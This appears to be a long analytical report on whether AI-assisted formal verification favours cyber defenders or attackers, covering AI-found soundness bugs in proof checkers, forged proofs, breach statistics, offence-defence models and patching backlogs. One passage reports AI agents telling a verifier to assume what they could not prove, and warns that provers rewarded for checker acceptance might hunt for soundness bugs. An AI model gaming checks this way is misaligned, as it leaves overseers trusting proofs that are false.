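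To cover this, researchers add wrong guesses to the model and require the record to be independent of the secret on those paths too. The prover then has many more paths to consider, and the processor's maker may not have published how the guessing works. Programmers may also have to make the processor wait at risky branches, which slows the program down. A new processor can take shortcuts that the model doesn't include. Some attacks exploit physical faults. In Rowhammer, for example, rapidly reading one row of memory flips bits in the rows next to it. A stronger prover makes the larger model easier to handle, but researchers can't add an effect to the model until somebody discovers it.

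### Proofs of false statements

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (May 2026) described a method of verifying cryptographic code with AI provers. They wrote that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Within three months, people using AI models had found several ways to make Lean accept proofs of false statements.

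Anyone who can prove one false statement can prove any statement. If 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 100 gives 0 = 100, and in the same way every number equals every other. It is then possible to prove *b′* ≥ *b* for any program, including one that empties the card.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these flaws with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That release fixed the flaw on 22 July. The attack needed a *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean and builds proofs. The attack could not get past Comparator, the tool that checks a finished proof against a trusted statement.

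Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have long suspected that this is true. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof that it is false, and so did nanoda, a checker written independently in Rust.

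The proof was a fake that exploited two flaws. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the account by Lean's developers. When a definition nested one type of data inside another, the kernel converted it to a simpler form. The conversion dropped some parts, so the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check those parts, but it had a flaw in how it checked expressions that extract one field from a record. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a part that the kernel didn't check.

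Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short example on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this flaw, unlike Hulin's, could get past Comparator. By 10 August the developers had fixed several more flaws. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five affected users of Comparator.

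Parts of Lean other than its kernel can accept a bad proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean putting blue check marks beside an absurdly short proof. The flaw was in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text, and Trail of Bits found it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

Rocq, in which Claude proved the 123 libraries, had flaws in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes one in the check that recursive functions always finish. Without that check, a function that never finishes can be used to prove anything. Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) describes another, which occurs when a user switches off a safety check for one section of a file. After that section, Rocq reports that the check is back on, but the kernel still doesn't apply it. Someone can then prove a false statement, and Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions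 doesn't reveal the problem. There was no fix when the report appeared.

Solvers have similar problems. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* traces one bug to a misplaced overflow check. The bug could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

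A soundness bug matters only if a proof uses it, and the known examples are so contrived that an honest prover would be unlikely to use one by accident. These bugs therefore don't mean that the large proofs of 2026 are wrong. But an AI model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof might look for such a bug. Philipp's agents used a much simpler method, telling the verifier to assume what they couldn't prove. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more cases like Kumar's because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

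### Could an attacker pass off bad code as verified?

Suppose a supplier sells the café a payment program with a theorem and a proof ten million lines long. The café's programmer reads the theorem, which is exactly what the café wants, and runs the checker, which accepts the proof. But the program steals money, and its proof relies on a proof that 0 = 1 hidden in the ten million lines.

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) exploited the same flaw as Kumar to "prove" that 0 = 1, and Lean reported no unproved assumptions. He compares the danger to a software supply-chain attack, because an honest project could import a malicious package that forges proofs within the project. The US National Vulnerability Database now lists the flaw (NVD, *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*). Governments also use proofs as evidence. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying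 security products, requires a mathematical proof that the product matches its specification.

Forged proofs have so far come from researchers, and an attacker would usually have easier options. A malicious package that can run programs inside Lean may be able to attack the customer's computer directly. A forged proof also leaves evidence of fraud, because anyone who runs it through a repaired checker will see it fail. A dishonest supplier would do better with a genuine proof of a slightly weaker theorem. Every checker would accept it, even after repairs, and the supplier could call the gap an honest mistake.

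The main defence against forged proofs is to run several checkers written by different people. To fool two of them, an attacker needs a single proof that exploits a flaw in each. Kumar's proof fooled both Lean and nanoda, but it worked only on an out-of-date version of nanoda, because nanoda's developers had fixed their flaw a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report about nanoda. Either way, users need the current version of every checker and should recheck old proofs after each fix.

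The checkers also have to be independent of each other. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean is derived directly from the official kernel's code and probably shares some of its bugs. It did share the bug Kumar used. The Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

The checker is probably the easiest part of the trusted base to defend. It is small, and many projects share it, so one repair protects them all. Defenders can also use AI models to search it for flaws before attackers do, which is more or less what happened in the summer of 2026. Specifications are harder to defend because each program needs its own.

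### Getting in without a flaw in the code

Many intruders never exploit a bug. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in 2025. The shares below come from Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, and from SecurityWeek, which adds the figure for stolen credentials:

| How the intruder first got in | Share of intrusions | Could proofs about code stop it? |
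| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 32% | Often |
| Deceiving someone by phone | 11% | No |
| Using access from an earlier break-in | 10% | Only if the earlier one used an exploit |
| Using stolen passwords or other credentials | 9% | No |
| Deceiving someone by email | 6% | Rarely |

The remaining 32% of intrusions began in other ways. If proofs had stopped every exploit in 2025 and attackers had done nothing differently, about two-thirds of the intrusions would still have happened.

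Verizon's annual report, which covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, gives a similar share. Exploits were the entry point in 31% of breaches, above stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). The previous year's figure was 20% (Security Point Break, 2026). Stolen credentials fell to 13%, partly because Verizon changed the way it counts them.

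According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), people contributed to 62% of breaches, for instance by falling for a trick, and 48% involved a third party such as a supplier. These figures overlap with the earlier ones because a single breach can easily involve an exploit, a person and a third party.

Proving code secure does little to stop attackers from deceiving the people who use it. FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report* describes a campaign in the first half of 2025 in which a group known as UNC6040 phoned companies' employees and persuaded them to hand over their login details and approve what looked like a legitimate business application. The attackers controlled the application and used it to copy the companies' data. The companies later received demands for money in return for keeping the data private.

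Suppose one of these companies had proved the following theorem about its software:

> An outside application can read customer records only if an employee has approved it.

The theorem would have been true throughout the theft, because an employee had approved the application. Similarly, a program proved to admit only people with the right password will still admit a thief who has stolen it.

The company could choose a stricter rule, such as requiring two employees to approve each application or limiting each application to reading 100 records a day. A prover can check that the software enforces the rule, but people have to choose it, and staff have to put up with the inconvenience.

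*Excessive permissions* make such break-ins worse. Intruders usually want more access than the first account gives them. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 83% of incidents in which intruders gained more privileges involved no exploited vulnerability. Often the account already had too many permissions, or an administrator had misconfigured something.

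Provers can help more here than with deception, because access rules are already a kind of logic. If cashiers at the café can edit the staff list, and anyone listed as "manager" can issue refunds, neither rule looks dangerous, but together they let a cashier change their own title and issue refunds. A solver can search for any series of permitted actions that lets a cashier issue a refund, and it would find this one at once. In a company with thousands of accounts and rules, nobody could check every combination by hand.

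Attackers can also poison a *dependency*, a piece of outside code that a program relies on, by taking over its maintainer's account. A proof about the whole program would help if the customer rechecked it after every update. For example, the proof would fail if a new version of a library wrote outside its allotted memory. But a library that secretly sent a copy of every transfer to a stranger would still satisfy a theorem that only rules out crashes and memory errors. To prevent that, the café would also have to specify where data may go.

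### Would defenders gain if attackers changed their methods?

If proofs closed off most exploits, attackers would put more effort into these other methods. Something similar has already happened with email phishing, which according to FIR Risk fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 17%, 14% and then 6% in 2025. Kutscher attributes the latest drop to better automated controls, and reports that attackers switched to phone calls. These figures are shares of cases, so they don't show whether total break-ins fell.

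Whether defenders gain depends on how much the attackers' new method costs. Suppose an exploit costs £10,000 to develop and works on 1,000 companies, so each break-in costs £10. Suppose also that a skilled caller charges £200 for each attempt to deceive an employee and succeeds one time in ten, so each break-in costs £2,000. A thief who had to switch from exploits to phone calls would pay 200 times as much per break-in. Many small companies would no longer be worth attacking, though a bank still would be.

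AI could shrink that difference. If an AI caller cost £2 an attempt and succeeded one time in twenty, a break-in would cost £40, only four times as much as with the exploit. The progress in AI that makes proofs cheaper may do the same for deception, which proving code secure would not prevent. Companies can respond by using login methods that have no password to give away, and by calling back on a known number before acting on an unusual request.

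A shift to deception would also limit the damage each break-in does. An exploit in an operating system can give an attacker control of the whole machine, and the same exploit can work on millions of machines, whereas a deceived employee can give away only what that employee has access to. If the software is proved to enforce its permissions, the intruder can't use a bug to get any further. Companies that have kept those permissions narrow would gain the most, but judging by the 83% figure, many have not.

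## If both sides have the same prover, which side gains more?

Attackers can deceive employees whether or not anyone has a prover. But suppose they keep looking for flaws in code, and have the same prover as the defenders. The prover makes searching easier by the same factor for both sides, so both search more, and that can change who wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that equal growth in effort tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

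### Half a wall

The balance between attack and defence can shift when both sides double their spending, though people who study war often treat it as a fixed ratio. On that assumption, if an invader needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a border wall to show why this can be wrong. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, invaders go round the end. If it spends twice as much, it can close the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first, even against an army twice the size.

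While defenders can cover only part of the border, extra effort on both sides mostly gives attackers more chances to find gaps, an effect Garfinkel and Dafoe call *gap exploitation*. Once defenders can cover nearly all of the border, extra attackers mostly run into defences, an effect called *defensive saturation*.

In software, the gaps are *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the developers don't. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, everyone who wants a program fixed counts as a single defender. Each side finds a random selection of the program's flaws. If both find the same flaw, the defender fixes it and the attacker gains nothing. Nobody adds new flaws during the search.

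Some conflicts never reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile attacks on a ship to increasingly favour the attacker as both sides fire more missiles. Each interceptor may miss, and a crew can launch only so many at once before they get in each other's way. So defenders with a prover can expect an eventual advantage only if they can find practically every flaw.

### A program with 100 flaws

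Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other side. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it (probability *p*) and the defenders miss it (probability 1 − *p*), so on average they have 100*p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws that only attackers find, on average | Chance that attackers have at least one |
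| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When *p* rises from 10% to 50%, attackers find five times as many flaws, while the share that defenders miss falls only from 90% to 50%. When *p* rises from 50% to 90%, attackers find only 1.8 times as many, but the share that defenders miss falls by a factor of five, from 50% to 10%.

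The attackers' work follows the same pattern. If defenders have found and fixed 50 of the 100 flaws, attackers need to find only two to expect one that still works. If defenders have fixed 90, attackers need to find ten, and if defenders have fixed 99, attackers need to find all 100.

The two sides may start out with different abilities. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which attackers find 5% and defenders find 20%. On average, attackers then have four usable flaws, meaning ones that they find and defenders miss. If better tools make both sides two and a half times as effective, that average rises to about six. It falls back to four if both sides become four times as effective, and to zero at five times, because defenders then find every flaw. As long as both sides improve by the same factor, attackers do best when defenders find half the flaws.

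The first row of the table matches Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so looking for flaws does little to protect anyone. His argument is right if defenders find 1% of the flaws, because they then remove only 1% of what attackers would have found, but wrong if they find 90%.

The last column is less encouraging for defenders. Even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, attackers have at least one usable flaw 63% of the time. To bring this below 5%, defenders would have to find about 99.95% of the flaws, or 99.995% if the program had 1,000 flaws. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same point about critical infrastructure, where an adversary needs only one overlooked vulnerability and defenders have to deal with all of them.

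### What a proof adds

Unlike a search, a proof can guarantee that software has no flaws of a certain kind, and then attackers can't find one, however good their prover is.

Suppose 70 of the 100 flaws let an attacker read or write memory that should be out of reach, and the defenders fix them all and prove that none are left. If both sides find 99% of the other 30, the chance that attackers have a usable flaw falls from 63% to 26%. But if both sides find only half of the 30, attackers still have an average of 7.5 usable flaws.

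A proof that covers only part of the program may help much less than one that is nearly complete, because attackers can concentrate on the unproved part. Suppose the program has 100 flaws and each side has enough time to find 10. Defenders find one of the attackers' 10, which leaves attackers with 9 usable flaws. If defenders then prove half the program secure and so remove 50 flaws, both sides can spend all their time on the other half. Each side again finds 10 flaws, but now defenders find 2 of the attackers' 10. Attackers still have 8 usable flaws, only one fewer than before. If the proof left 20 flaws in the program, attackers would have 5 usable ones, and if it left 10 they would have none, because both sides would find them all.

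Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. If each yearly release added 100 flaws and both sides found 99% of them, attackers would have a 63% chance of a usable flaw each year and a 95% chance of at least one within three years. A company could avoid this, for the kinds of flaw its theorem covers, by releasing each new version only after the prover had finished.

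### When both sides find the same flaws

If both sides have the same prover, they will probably find more flaws in common than they would by chance. In the extreme case, the prover finds the same flaws every time. A defender who ran it first could then fix everything that attackers would find with it, even if it missed half the flaws in the program.

Real AI models give different results from one run to the next, but a flaw that is hard for one copy will usually be hard for another. Suppose 50 of the flaws are easy, with a 90% chance that each side finds them, and 50 are hard, with a 10% chance. Each side still finds half the flaws on average, but attackers find only 9 that defenders miss, compared with 25 if every flaw were equally hard. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that more overlap between the two sides' findings favours the defender, and they suggest that highly optimised tools may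 overlap more than human researchers do.

There is little evidence on how often attackers and defenders would find the same bugs. Google's language model and fuzzer found only some of the same bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but those are very different methods, and two copies of one prover would presumably overlap more.

It also matters who finds a shared flaw first, because attackers can use it until defenders fix it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) estimates the share of flaws that attackers find first as their discovery rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates. Attackers are therefore first to half the flaws if both sides work at the same speed, and to a quarter if defenders are three times as fast. This is one reason to give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

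Defenders may also face many attackers at once. Suppose each run of a tool has a 10% chance of finding each of 100 flaws. If 20 attackers and the defender each run it once, the attackers together find about 88 flaws, and the defender misses about 79 of those. If the defender runs it 20 times instead, that 79 falls to about 11. So when both sides are searching for flaws, having the same tool isn't enough, and defenders need to run it roughly as many times as all their attackers combined. But they need only one finished proof, however many attackers there are.

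People who use the same program can share the cost of searching it for vulnerabilities or proving it secure. This works well for a common library but not for software a company wrote for itself. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that even companies that host their services on Google's infrastructure often have enough software of their own that they need to spend separately on security.

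### Many attacks against many layers

Most companies use several layers of protection, such as passwords, firewalls and software that detects intruders, so that they don't rely on one program being free of flaws. Lohn (2026) asks in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* how many layers companies would need if AI let attackers launch enormous numbers of attacks that were all different. Today a worm may attack a company thousands of times, but the copies are so alike that usually either all fail or all succeed.

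In Lohn's simplest model, an attack has to get past every layer. Write *f* for the chance that a layer fails, *k* for the number of layers and *N* for the number of attacks. One attack gets through with probability *fᵏ*, so the chance that at least one does is:

> 1 − (1 − *fᵏ*)ᴺ

Lohn's main result is that fairly small improvements in layered defences can make up for exponential growth in attacks. Suppose a company has ten layers, each of which fails 43% of the time. The chance that at least one of five attacks gets through is about 1 in 1,000. If the number of attacks grew a millionfold, to five million, the company could keep the same level of risk by increasing the number of layers to 27, or by improving the existing ten until each failed about 11% of the time.

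Some layers of defence only delay attackers until someone notices the intrusion. If AI speeds up attack and detection equally, each attack is as likely to fail as before, but attackers can make more attempts in the same time. If breaking a layer takes about as long as detecting the intruder, about 14 more layers offset the extra attempts from a millionfold speedup on both sides. A change in relative speed matters much more. If attackers become twice as fast and detection doesn't improve, the defender needs twice as many layers to keep each attack's chance of success the same.

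Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer they have beaten stays beaten until the company detects them and repairs everything. If there are 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about 1 in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers only doubles it.

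These results depend on the layers failing independently. If all of them run on the same operating system, one flaw in it could let an attacker past every layer at once. If there is a 1% chance that attackers know of such a flaw, the risk of a break-in can't fall below 1%, no matter how many layers the company adds. An attacker with a strong prover would have good reason to look for these flaws, and a defender would have good reason to verify the operating system first.

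Lohn also assumes that all the layers are equally strong. This is cautious because, for a given average failure rate, equal layers are the easiest to get through. Lohn gives the example of a system with one defence that always fails and another that never does. They fail half the time on average, but together they stop every attack. A proof might provide the defence that never fails, at least against attacks that the theorem covers.

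### Routes that go round the proof

In Lohn's model, attackers have to face every layer, but in a real company they may be able to avoid most of them. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore models many separate routes to the same target. If a route has three layers that each fail 10% of the time, an attack along it succeeds once in 1,000. With 100 such routes, the chance that at least one works rises to 9.5%, so extra routes help the attacker.

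One of its examples, with invented probabilities, compares two ways of stealing a company's data. A direct attack on the database has a one in a billion chance of success. Tricking a developer and using the passwords saved in their browser has a 0.045% chance, 450,000 times higher. If the company proved the direct attack impossible, its total risk would still be about 0.045%.

The company would gain more by closing the second route, for example by stopping developers' own computers from reaching the data at all. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that forgotten exceptions and misconfigurations often reopen routes that a company thinks it has closed. A prover could check whether the route was still open, just as it checked whether the café's cashiers could give themselves permission to issue refunds. The company could rerun the check whenever someone changed a rule.

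### Do the published forecasts take proof into account?

Researchers disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, but most of their arguments are about finding and fixing flaws. These arguments may not apply to proof.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect attackers to gain more in the short term because of asymmetries between the two sides and economic factors. They reviewed existing uses and found that AI had influenced attack more than defence. Defenders used it mainly to test software and detect intruders, and much less to repair flaws. Most AI attacks on software were still confined to research, but criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people.

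That forecast is mostly about attacks, bug-finding and repair. Guo and colleagues also discuss formal verification, and think secure design could eventually help shift the advantage to defenders. But they describe verification as labour-intensive, because experts must step in when a proof fails and rewrite proofs when the software changes. Claude's verification of 123 libraries in October 2026 weakens this part of their case, though somebody still has to repair those proofs after each update. They also excluded attacks on cryptography as beyond AI's abilities, but Claude's attack on HAWK has since shown otherwise.

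*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that AI favours attackers. It reports an experiment of 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. In each 15-minute match, both teams had a copy of the same vulnerable computer. One agent on each team defended its copy while another tried to break into the other team's.

| Result | Share of the 46 team entries |
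| --- | --- |
| Attacker broke into the other team's computer | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept all intruders out | 15.2% |

When defenders only had to fix a flaw, they did significantly better than attackers. When they also had to keep the computer working, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) says that this study "empirically refute[s]" the view that AI helps offence more. The two papers share several authors, and both come largely from the company Alias Robotics.

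"Refutes" is too strong. With only 46 entries, the gap between 28.3% and 23.9% is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from 22 percentage points in the attackers' favour to 14 in the defenders'. The defending agents also started with full control of their computers, while the attacking agents were given only an address. Balassone and colleagues counted a defence as complete if no intruder got in, even if the attacker had failed to find a flaw. The agents patched one computer in minutes, whereas a software company must get its fix to all its customers.

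The experiment also didn't involve proof. The agents were repairing computers during an attack, and nobody tried to prove that the repaired versions were secure. But more than half of the defenders who fixed a flaw failed to keep every service running, which shows why the buffer program's specification had to define which messages to accept as well as which to reject.

The Cloud Security Alliance argues that attackers have a structural advantage because they choose where to look, while defenders have to cover everything. A defender does have to deal with every attack, but a single proof can rule out billions of them at once. The argument applies better to a whole company, where attackers can choose between the software, the staff and the suppliers. The Alliance still expects defenders to gain the advantage over time if they close off routes of attack and use AI to remove flaws.

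Lohn (2025) collected nine published arguments that offence has the advantage in computer security and nine that defence does, then considered how AI might affect each of them and 48 other claims about cyber conflict. The study lists 44 possible effects but gives no overall answer, since some help attackers, some help defenders and others could help either side. Several concern the same activity. In patching, for example, AI could find flaws and write patches faster, but attackers could use it to look for flaws that are hard to patch.

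Lohn's list of ways to harden software doesn't mention proof, but a prover would help with some of them, such as writing secure code and rewriting insecure code. Lohn notes that looking for flaws helps both sides, whereas rewriting code to remove them is not an offensive act. Proof has uses of both kinds, since small proofs can guide an attacker's search but a finished proof of security mostly helps the defender.

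Lohn also argues that defenders will often have more powerful AI during an intrusion. They can run large models on their own machines, while an intruder who uses too much computing power or sends too much data risks being noticed. This advantage wouldn't apply to most uses of a prover, because an attacker who has a copy of the program can run the prover on it for months before the intrusion.

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, predicts phases that also concern search and repair. First, AI makes flaws easier to find, and companies then turn the search into a routine service. Next, they build it into software development, so that AI finds and fixes flaws before a release. Finally, customers use their own AI agents to repair programs without waiting for the vendor. Schneier and his co-authors call these phases speculation.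 In the 100-flaw model, the phases would move defenders towards the table's 99% row, but attackers would still have a good chance of finding a flaw.

Schneier was more optimistic about new software in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026). He argues that finding flaws is more valuable to defenders, because once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it again. He expects AI to remove the obvious flaws first, which would make the remaining ones harder to find and more valuable. Attackers can spread the effort of finding a flaw across many targets, and defenders can spread it by sharing what they find.

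Schneier also calls code without any vulnerabilities "an impossible goal" and hopes instead for code without any that are easy to find. He is probably right about vulnerabilities in general, because nobody can write down everything a program should never do. But a proof can rule out a particular kind of flaw, such as writing outside a buffer, as long as the machine behaves as the proof assumes. If AI can write new programs together with such proofs, the case for defenders is stronger than Schneier makes it. This doesn't extend to old software, much of which has no security team and some of which nobody can update.

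## How long would existing software stay exposed while proofs spread?

Even if provers eventually favour defenders, the benefit could take years to reach software people already use. An attacker can use an exploit the day they find it, but a proof protects a customer only after someone has written the specification, repaired the code, released the new version and installed it. This might take a few months for well-maintained software, but some devices will stay exposed until their owners throw them away.

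Suppose the café takes 100 days in total: 30 to agree on what its program should do, 10 for the proof, 15 for repairs and 45 to update every branch. A prover ten times as fast would cut the proof to one day, but the last branch would still wait 91 days. A thief whose search took 10 days with the old prover would need one day with the new one, and could start stealing as soon as the search ended.

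### Languages without a mathematical model

A proof about source code needs a formal model of the programming language, which defines exactly what each statement does. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an analysis of what stops people from using verification, gives COBOL as an example of a language without a complete model. Banks and governments still rely on COBOL, but each vendor added its own extensions, so a model of the official language would not fit most existing programs. Researchers who tried to build a model in the 1990s said it applied to only 40% of COBOL. Software that runs on several processor cores at once is also difficult to verify, and the multi-core version of seL4 still had no proof when the analysis appeared.

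Proofs about compiled programs avoid part of this problem. Leip notes that Zellic's method can cover programs from many compilers and languages because it deals only with the processor's instructions. In principle that includes COBOL, but much COBOL code runs on mainframes, whose processors would need their own model. The bank would still have to specify what its program should do.

### Finding out what old software is for

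The people who wrote a bank's software may have left long ago. Even for popular open-source programs, much of the knowledge about what the code should do is scattered across old emails, bug reports and users' habits. An AI that rewrote such a program and proved the new version correct could easily leave out something that nobody had written down. Suppose the café's tills refresh the balance on their screens by requesting a transfer of £0. If the repaired program accepts only positive amounts, as its specification requires, every till will stop working.

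Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how they could prove something and now ask what they can prove. Tolmach and Klaus likewise say that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. This work is slow even for specialists. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) says that the company's auditors rarely attempt a complete proof because an audit lasts only a few weeks and the code is often new, still changing and not fully specified.

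Theorems that a program never crashes will probably spread first, because they avoid most of these difficulties. Theorems about who is allowed to see data or spend money will take longer.

Larger programs may also need disproportionately more work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests, from limited data, that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's length. It takes seL4 as the reference, at 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. If AI makes the work *s* times as fast, a program of *n* lines would take:

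> 20 × (*n* ÷ 10,000)² ÷ *s* person-years.

Verifying a program of 100,000 lines would therefore take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times as fast. The analysis estimated that AI would probably speed up the work by three to ten times over the next few years. It concluded that, without a major effort to improve the AI, only projects well below 500,000 lines could realistically be verified.

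The October 2026 proofs suggest that the rule that proof size grows with the square of code size was too pessimistic for simple properties. The rule combines two findings, that specifications grow in proportion to code and that proofs grow with the square of the specification. But a requirement that a program never crash stays the same length however large the program is, so the first finding doesn't apply to it. The rule may still hold for proofs that a program does everything it should, but the cost estimate is based on seL4 alone.

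### 5,087 reports and 629 repairs

Once a prover has exposed a flaw, the program's developers have to accept a repair. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software over the previous year. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Suspected by a Claude model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
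| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At 629 repairs a year, the other 4,458 would take about seven years. The pace should increase because many of the reports are recent. Some reports will also turn out to be false alarms, since 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review.

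Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company now considers how many reports a project already has before sending more.

Waiting is risky because other people may find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already repaired by the time Anthropic reported them. If maintainers and other researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too. VulnCheck also reports that software companies' own security teams are struggling with the number of reports.

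Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They could approve their own changes, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. So for open-source software, the main delay seems to be getting a person to review and accept the repair.

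A proof could shorten that review for a maintainer who distrusts AI-written code. But some maintainers don't want AI-written code at all, and a proof won't necessarily persuade them to take responsibility for it. They may be more willing if they help write the specification.

People may also ignore verified software that already exists. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for protecting web connections, but few people use it. Programs that use OpenSSL can't simply switch to miTLS, because they would have to call its functions differently. Minor problems can hinder even developers who want verified code. Firefox's developers had trouble adopting HACL*, a verified cryptography library, partly because its machine-generated code did not match their usual style.

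### Getting repairs installed

A fix protects only the customers who install it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used, which should be the most urgent to fix. According to CPO Magazine, Verizon found that organisations patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. The data end in October 2025, before the AI models of 2026 began finding thousands of flaws.

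*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Each *instance* is a listed flaw in a particular place, so one flaw on a thousand computers counts as a thousand instances. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of repair soon.

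Organisations repaired more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million. The backlog still open after four weeks grew from about 80 million to 184 million. It would have reached about 142 million if the share left open had stayed at 27%. Abbasi concludes that people can't keep up by hand and that companies need to automate repairs. Qualys sells tools for this, but the figures support the conclusion reasonably well.

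Large organisations are slow partly because an update may break something, so they test it first. Schneier on Security suggests that AI could test updates in a simulated copy of the customer's system. A prover could sometimes do better. The original buffer program had a faulty check, *n* + 8 ≤ 1,024, and the repaired one uses *n* ≤ 1,016. The vendor could prove this:

> For every *n* below 4,294,967,288, the old and new programs do the same thing.

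The only other values are the eight that cause an overflow. A customer who accepted this theorem could install the update without fearing that it would reject ordinary messages, and might do so in a day instead of a month.

Some devices will never get an update. Schneier expects internet-connected cars, refrigerators and cameras to be particularly vulnerable, along with old software in power grids, refineries and chemical plants. Medical device makers have to satisfy regulators before they change anything. A factory operator may prefer the risk of an attack to the certain cost of stopping the machines to install an update.

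Owners of devices that nobody can repair can still put a filter between the device and the network. Schneier imagines AI systems that block malicious inputs before they reach vulnerable software. For a device running the old buffer program, the filter only needs to reject lengths above 1,016, and its few lines of code would be easy to prove correct. The filter would protect the device, provided that every message passes through it.

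### Keeping a proof up to date

Even after a company installs verified software, each new version must be proved again. *libshrincs a C implementation with a machine checked security proof* (2026) describes how this works for a small cryptographic library. One proof shows that the cryptographic design is secure, and another shows that the C code follows the specification. Changing the code may mean repairing the second proof, and changing the specification may mean repairing both.

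The developer warns that no cryptographic library in real use should depend on one company's AI model to maintain its proofs. If the company raised its prices or withdrew the model, the maintainers might be unable to finish the next release. The developer had not yet tested whether *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, could maintain the proofs instead.

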